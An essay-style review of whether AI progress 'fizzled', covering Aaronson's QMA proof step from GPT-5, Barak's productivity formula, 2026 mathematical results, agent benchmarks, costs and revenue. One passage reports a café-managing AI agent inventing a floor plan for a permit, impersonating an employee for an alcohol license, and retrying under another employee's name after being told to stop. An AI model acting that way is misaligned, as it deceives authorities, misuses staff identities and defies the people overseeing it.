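In September 2025, Aaronson described in *The QMA Singularity* how GPT-5 had supplied a key step in one of his proofs. QMA is the quantum counterpart of the complexity class NP. A prover, Merlin, sends a quantum state to a verifier, Arthur, as evidence that the answer to a question is yes, and Arthur checks it on a quantum computer. In the standard definition, if the answer is yes, Merlin can send a state that Arthur accepts with probability at least 2/3. If the answer is no, Arthur accepts with probability at most 1/3, whatever Merlin sends.

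In June 2025, Stacey Jeffery and Freek Witteveen found a way to reduce Arthur's chance of rejecting good evidence to 1/exp(exp(n)), where n is the length of the input. Aaronson and Witteveen wanted to prove that no method that treated Arthur's procedure as a black box could do better. Arthur's best chance of accepting was the largest eigenvalue of a matrix E(θ), which depended on an angle θ. They needed to show that this eigenvalue could not stay extremely close to 1 over a range of angles if it was small elsewhere.

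Aaronson asked GPT-5. Its first answer was wrong, and he explained why. After half an hour of such exchanges, it proposed the function

Tr[(I − E(θ))^(−1)] = Σ 1/(1 − λ_i(θ)),

where the λ_i are the eigenvalues of E. If any eigenvalue comes close to 1, its term in the sum becomes enormous. The function is also a ratio of polynomials of limited degree in the sine and cosine of θ, and mathematicians already had bounds on how fast such functions can grow. That was enough to complete the proof.

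Aaronson thought he and Witteveen would have solved the problem themselves in a week or two. A reader, Phillip Harris, soon suggested the simpler function det(I − E), the product of all the terms 1 − λ_i. The revised version of *Limits to black-box amplification in QMA* (Aaronson, Harris and Witteveen, 2025) uses det(I − E), so GPT-5's function is no longer part of the proof.

Other readers recognized GPT-5's function as a close relative of standard tools in the study of random matrices. This fits Aaronson's 2023 worry that language models might only recombine ideas from their training data. But the proof needed only recombination, and Aaronson wrote that an AI able to supply insights that "should've been" obvious speeds up discovery. He had tried similar problems on reasoning models a year earlier, with much worse results. Aaronson still chose the problem, noticed the mistakes and checked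 the answer, so GPT-5 was not acting as an autonomous agent, and the episode would fit a world where AI systems are only improved versions of GPT-4.

### Barak on falling prices and unautomated tasks

Barak, who had joined OpenAI by early 2024, set out his view in a Windows on Theory essay in November 2025. He started from METR's trend and rounded the doubling time to six months, so that time horizons quadruple each year. He was sure that models do worse on real work than on benchmarks, but thought this "messiness tax" might be a constant factor, in which case it would matter little in the long run. Even if horizons on real work were a sixteenth as long, AI would be only two years behind the benchmark trend.

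He did not believe in a data wall. He agreed that more data of the same type brings diminishing returns, but said recent progress had mostly not come from larger amounts of Internet text. He thought AI might slow down if models needed new knowledge that they could get only by running experiments or acting in the world, but he saw no sign of such a slowdown yet.

Barak also estimated that the price of a fixed level of AI capability falls by a factor of ten or more each year. A task that costs $100 when AI first manages it would cost $10 a year later and $1 the year after. This considerably weakens the argument that AI might remain more expensive than people. Wiblin had noted that some agents cost hundreds of dollars an hour to run, about as much as a software engineer, but if Barak's estimate holds, only the newest abilities would be that expensive.

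Cheap and capable AI could still have a limited effect. For this, Barak used a simplified model from the economist Benjamin Jones. Suppose AI cannot do a fraction ρ of the tasks in research and development, and is λ times as productive as people on the rest. Work that used to take one hour now takes ρ hours for the human part and (1 − ρ)/λ hours for the AI part, so productivity rises by a factor of

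1/(ρ + (1 − ρ)/λ).

If a quarter of the tasks are not automated and AI is ten times as productive on the others, the gain is 1/(0.25 + 0.075), or about 3.1. However large λ becomes, the gain cannot exceed 1/ρ, which is 4 here.

| Share not automated (ρ) | AI 10 times as productive | AI 100 times as productive | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 25% | 3.1 | 3.9 | 4 |
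| 10% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

If ρ stays at 25%, the step from tenfold to hundredfold AI raises productivity by only about a quarter, and all further improvement adds about 3%. AI's effect on productivity would almost stop growing even though its capabilities kept improving as fast as ever. For this to count as AI-Fizzle, however, ρ would have to stay much higher than 25%, since a fourfold gain in research productivity would hardly be a disappointment.

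The same logic limits how much AI can raise total output by automating one part of the economy. Barak estimated that automating all software work would raise GDP by about 2%. Automating all cognitive labor, which makes up roughly 30% of GDP, would raise it by a little over 40%, a large gain if it happened within a decade. He added that AI could contribute more by helping people in other industries find new ideas.

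Much therefore depends on how fast ρ falls. Barak considered an optimistic case in which it shrinks as fast as time horizons grow, to a quarter of its value each year, and called this "very aggressive and arguably unrealistic." This case also ignores diffusion, the spread of a technology into use, since firms may not automate a task just because AI can do it. For the past 80 years, automation has advanced steadily, by at most a few percent a year. Barak thought a more reasonable assumption might be that AI takes over about 9% of the remaining tasks each year. Starting from no automation in 2025, ρ would then reach a quarter around 2040. At 1% a year, ρ would still be 78% in 2050, and even infinitely productive AI could raise productivity by at most 29% over those 25 years.

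## 2026: the scenario compared with AI's capabilities, costs and economic effects

In 2023, Aaronson worried that language models might never get far beyond their training data. GPT-5's contribution to his QMA proof didn't settle the question, because it only required combining known tools in a new way. In 2026, AI systems began to solve problems that mathematicians had been unable to solve for decades.

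### New knowledge in mathematics

In May, an unreleased OpenAI model disproved a widely believed conjecture about the unit distance problem, which asks how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Wiblin says in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* that all the ingredients were somewhere in the literature, but that one technique came from a field few people working on the problem knew. When he recorded his analysis on July 3, he was a little surprised that AI had not achieved more in mathematics. On October 6, OpenAI released 372 results at once (Aaronson 2026).

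Between those dates came a result on the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how a fluid moves:

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + νΔu + f, with ∇·u = 0.

Here u is the fluid's velocity, p its pressure, ν its viscosity and f an external force. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a flow that starts out smooth can break down after a finite time. In September, OpenAI released a 166-page proof by one of its models that such a flow can break down if a suitable smooth force acts on the fluid. The model also verified the proof in Lean, a system that checks every logical step. The case without a force remains open.

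Aaronson (2026) says the computation cost at least about $15 million. The proof built on an approach that the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had pioneered, so it was not the work of AI alone. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had also made progress on the problem before OpenAI took it up, and their account of what happened differs from OpenAI's.

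In November, AI settled a conjecture that Aaronson himself had posed with Andris Ambainis in 2009. It concerns polynomials p of degree d that take n bits as input and always give a value between 0 and 1. The influence of bit i measures how much p changes, on average, when that bit flips:

Inf_i(p) = E[(p(x) − p(x^(i)))²],

where x is a random input and x^(i) is the same input with bit i flipped. The conjecture holds that if p varies appreciably, at least one bit has an influence of at least 1/poly(d), meaning one over some fixed power of d. The new proof gives roughly 1/d⁶.

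This matters for quantum computing because such a polynomial describes the probability that a quantum algorithm answers yes. If the algorithm reads its input T times, the degree is at most 2T. An ordinary computer can therefore read the most influential bit, then the next, and stop when no influential bit remains. By then the polynomial is nearly constant, so the computer can give the answer for most inputs after reading at most a fixed power of T bits. In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, Aaronson (2026) wrote that humans would very likely have found a proof given some more years.

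According to *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture* (Blanc, Docter and colleagues, 2026), David Turturean found the proof with a research system at the startup Physical Superintelligence, which ran a non-public Anthropic model. Blanc, Docter and colleagues wrote a readable version and connected each of the four main steps to existing work, so the proof may be another case of skilled recombination.

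That is harder to say of the October proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that many optimization problems are hard even to solve approximately. Aaronson's wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked toward a proof for many years. She found OpenAI's paper horribly written but thought it contained a completely new kind of code, "some alien craziness."

Aaronson's worry has therefore failed as a forecast. But he had allowed for a switch to a new paradigm, and developers did partly switch. Their models still begin by learning to predict human text, but reinforcement learning can then take them beyond what any human has written. Training on text alone might still have led to the ceiling he feared.

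Mathematics is also a poor stand-in for science in general. Barak pointed out in Windows on Theory's *Math after AI* (2026) that solving an open problem is the easiest way to verify that work is both new and interesting. A computer can check a proof in a data center, but a new drug has to go through trials on people.

Even a celebrated result may have little practical effect. In November, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a faster method for finding the cheapest network that connects a set of points. According to Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, they credited the main ideas entirely to OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. The method removes the inverse Ackermann function from its running time. This factor grows without limit in theory but never exceeds about 4 for any network a computer could store.

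Cryptography is an exception. Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *AI #197* that in early December, after a series of advances in the field, eight technology companies and the US government urged a rapid move to encryption that can withstand quantum computers.

### Agents on long and messy tasks

Aaronson's 2024 version of a fizzle had no stable autonomous agents. Wiblin dates the arrival of useful ones to the end of 2025, when tens of thousands of programmers found they could leave substantial projects to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. As far as he could tell, nobody had added the abilities that skeptics said were missing, such as world models. More data and computation had made mistakes at each step rare enough for long chains of steps to succeed.

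Time horizons doubled every seven months until mid-2024 and every four months after that. By July 2026, the best models often completed tasks that take a person 12 to 24 hours, and METR no longer had tasks hard enough to measure the models properly.

These horizons still refer to a 50% success rate, and retrying does not always help. A rule of thumb at METR is that models always complete about a third of the tasks at this level, sometimes complete another third, and never complete the rest. If each attempt at a task in the middle third had an independent 50% chance of success, five attempts would solve 66% of all the tasks, compared with 97% if the same odds applied to every task.

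On messier work, the results Wiblin collected range from excellent to poor:

| Test | The work | Result by mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Well-defined computer tasks from 44 professions | AI graders preferred the human's answer to Claude Fable 5's less than 5% of the time |
| Vending-Bench 2 | Running a simulated vending machine, starting with $500 | About $10,000, against an estimated $60,000 or more for a good human player |
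| AA-Briefcase | A month of work in fields such as product management | Fable did everything a task required about 3% of the time |
| Café in Stockholm | Managing a real café and its two baristas | The bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000 in two months |
| Shop in San Francisco | Managing a real shop | The bank balance fell from $94,000 to $64,000 in about three months |

The company Andon Labs set up the café and the shop. The café's AI manager found an electricity supplier and usually ordered the day's food, but it also bought 120 eggs for a café that had no way to cook them. It invented a floor plan for a permit application and impersonated an employee while seeking an alcohol license. When told to stop, it tried again under another employee's name.

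New cafés often fail under human managers too, and AI agents a year or two earlier tended to forget what they were doing altogether. Wiblin describes their progress on messy tasks as a move from "catastrophic failure to mere failure." No test can yet measure whether the gap between AI's performance on tidy and messy work is closing, and he considers this one of the most important open questions about AI's future. If the gap stayed wide, AI could excel at mathematics and programming while most jobs still needed people.

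### The cost of AI and of people

In January, Wiblin argued that AI was on its way to costing more than the people it might replace, but by July he had largely withdrawn the claim. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had analyzed METR's tasks and found that AI's cost stayed at around 3% of a person's as the tasks grew longer. Models' reasoning now takes far longer, mainly because people give them bigger jobs, which would also take a person longer.

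This is the best evidence so far against the 2023 argument that costs would exceed benefits. However, it comes from a single benchmark and leaves out the cost of checking the AI's work, which in practice can make up most of the total.

A user could also have a model do about 30 times as much thinking and still pay no more than they would for a person. Wiblin expects this to bring a one-time jump in performance, not always a large one, rather than faster progress.

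The Navier-Stokes proof cost about 15 times the $1 million prize for the problem, which shows how expensive the newest abilities can be. If Barak is right that the price of a fixed capability falls tenfold each year, a similar proof would cost less than the prize after about 14 months and around $15,000 after three years.

Those savings cannot currently come from cheaper chips. Computation had become about 30% cheaper each year for a decade, but the rent for an Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022, rose by half between December 2025 and July 2026. Wiblin attributes this to demand for AI growing faster than the supply of chips, even though the world's available computation was tripling every year. Such a shortage could keep AI expensive for a while, but if AI were not worth its price, one would expect a surplus of chips instead.

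### Revenue and output

Anthropic's revenue reached an annual rate of $47 billion in May, and Wiblin expected Anthropic and OpenAI together to pass $200 billion by the end of the year. He also estimated that Anthropic charged more than twice what it cost to answer a prompt, so it was not growing just by selling below cost.

By Barak's GDP test, these sums are still small. The world produces well over $100 trillion of goods and services a year, so $200 billion is less than 0.2% of the total. Even if all of it were new output in one year, it would add less than 0.2 percentage points to that year's growth. Revenue leaves out the value customers get beyond what they pay, but a change on the scale of the industrial revolution would have to be many times larger.

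The industry was also spending perhaps $600 billion on data centers and equipment in 2026. This spending can raise GDP while construction continues, but it reflects what companies expect from AI rather than what AI has done for the economy.

AI's economic impact could fall short even if its capabilities don't stall. Even in programming, where AI agents do best, output may grow much less than coding speed. If coding makes up 40% of the work behind a new piece of software and AI makes it three times as fast, a company could release about 36% more software, by the productivity formula Barak used. Even instant coding would allow only about 67% more.

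AI companies may be producing code much faster without a lasting increase in the pace of AI progress. Anthropic reported that Claude wrote 80% of the company's merged code and that each employee shipped eight times as much code as 18 months earlier. By Anthropic's own index, its Mythos model brought six months' worth of progress in three months. Over the next two months, progress returned to its earlier pace, even though staff used Mythos heavily in their research. Wiblin suspects that the jump came from the model's size, and that a shortage of chips for experiments limits what faster coding can achieve. But he warns against reading much into two data points.

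### Political limits

The US government showed in June 2026 that it could take a leading model off the market. The White House used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw Fable a few days after customers started using it. Aaronson saw this as punishment for the company's independence from the administration, not as an attempt to slow AI in general. By early August, he was again naming Fable among the models his readers could consult.

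The supply of computation was still tripling annually in mid-2026, despite opposition to data centers. In *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (Windows on Theory, July 2026), Barak wrote that political headwinds "could end up slowing progress" in the United States, while China's public was far more positive about AI. A purely American slowdown might therefore change which country leads without causing a worldwide fizzle.

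Some of the pressure for limits came from within the industry. More than 1,350 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement calling for an international effort to make the speed of AI development manageable. In December, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was still describing what AI legislation should contain. No government had caused a fizzle "by political fiat", though it remained possible.

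### How the authors and forecasters judged 2026

In his September essay, Aaronson declared that the Singularity had begun but called it "wildly unevenly distributed." He did not expect anyone to need him to prove a theorem again, though he still unloaded his own dishwasher. His test was whether the previous weeks' news would have looked to him, twenty years earlier, like the beginning of a Singularity, and he thought it clearly would have.

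Aaronson became more certain in November, when Alpöge used Anthropic models to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous statement about how regularly the prime numbers are spread. The proof took 17.4 million lines of Lean code. A week earlier, forecasters had expected a proof around 2035, according to a comment by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026). On November 25, Aaronson wrote in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026) that he felt for the first time that a proof of P ≠ NP was not far. Such a proof would settle the P versus NP question, from which he and Barak had borrowed the format of their five worlds.

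He also hoped that this would "merely" be a singularity for people who work on hard mathematics. Such an outcome could still be AI-Fizzle by the historical standard, since a revolution confined to mathematics need not change the economy as much as computers did. It would hardly fit the other standard, because AI progress would not have stalled.

Barak was calmer in 2026 but no closer to predicting a fizzle. Early in the year, he saw continued "exponential improvements in capabilities." In a July essay, he thought it quite possible that AI would bring a golden age, then asked how the transition to AGI might go badly in the next decade or so. His answers included misuse, loss of control, concentration of power and a shift toward authoritarian countries. If things did go badly, he expected a "hot mess" of many causes. These dangers belong to the AI-Dystopia and Paperclipalypse scenarios. A fizzle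 would not have fitted an essay about catastrophes, but Barak also assumed that AGI would arrive.

Useful agents also arrived about a year earlier than Wiblin might have guessed, and AI revenue grew faster than he or almost anyone else expected. On balance, he moved his AGI forecast about a year earlier. If AI-Fizzle means disappointment relative to expectations, this is direct evidence against it so far. It is weaker evidence about the future, because forecasters who have been too cautious may overcorrect.

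Doubts about the speed of change are a separate issue. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, Williams (2026) distinguishes the direction AI is heading from how fast and how far it will go. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think people and organizations will change more slowly and that this will set the pace of AI's effects.

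Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect AI to have a large effect that arrives slowly. This is closer to Futurama than to AI-Fizzle, which requires the eventual effect to be small, though it sounds like an impact shortfall. Steam engines and electricity also took decades to transform industry, because factories had to reorganize around them, and neither is considered a fizzle. Whether a slow transformation by AI would lead to Futurama or AI-Dystopia depends on who benefits, which is one reason Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan want institutions to reform.

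### If progress halted today

If developers stopped improving AI in December 2026, the people who expect self-improving AI within 12 to 18 months, including many of the smartest people Aaronson knows, would be badly disappointed. By the historical yardstick, however, whether AI had fizzled would depend on how much work existing systems could take over once they were widely used.

A rough calculation based on the computer boom suggests where the line between AI-Fizzle and the other scenarios might lie. US productivity growth rose from about 1.5% a year before 1995 to nearly 3% in the following decade, in large part because of computers. After nine years, output per hour was about 13% higher than it would have been at the earlier rate. By Barak's estimate, cognitive labor makes up roughly 30% of GDP. If AI did a share s of that labor at negligible cost and people moved to other work just as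 productive, output would rise by a factor of 1/(1 − 0.3s). To raise output by 13%, AI would have to do just under 40% of cognitive labor.

That is a low bar for the computer revolution as a whole, which began before 1995 and continued after 2004, but it may still be hard for today's models to reach. They could probably complete well over 40% of the neatly defined tasks in a test like GDPval, but someone has to define those tasks, check the answers and handle the work between tasks.

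The economic effect also depends on how quickly firms adopt AI. If existing models were capable enough and firms handed over 9% of the remaining cognitive work each year, AI would be doing 40% of cognitive work in about five years. At 1% a year, that would take about half a century, and AI would add an average of only a quarter of a percentage point to annual growth, too little for most people to notice.
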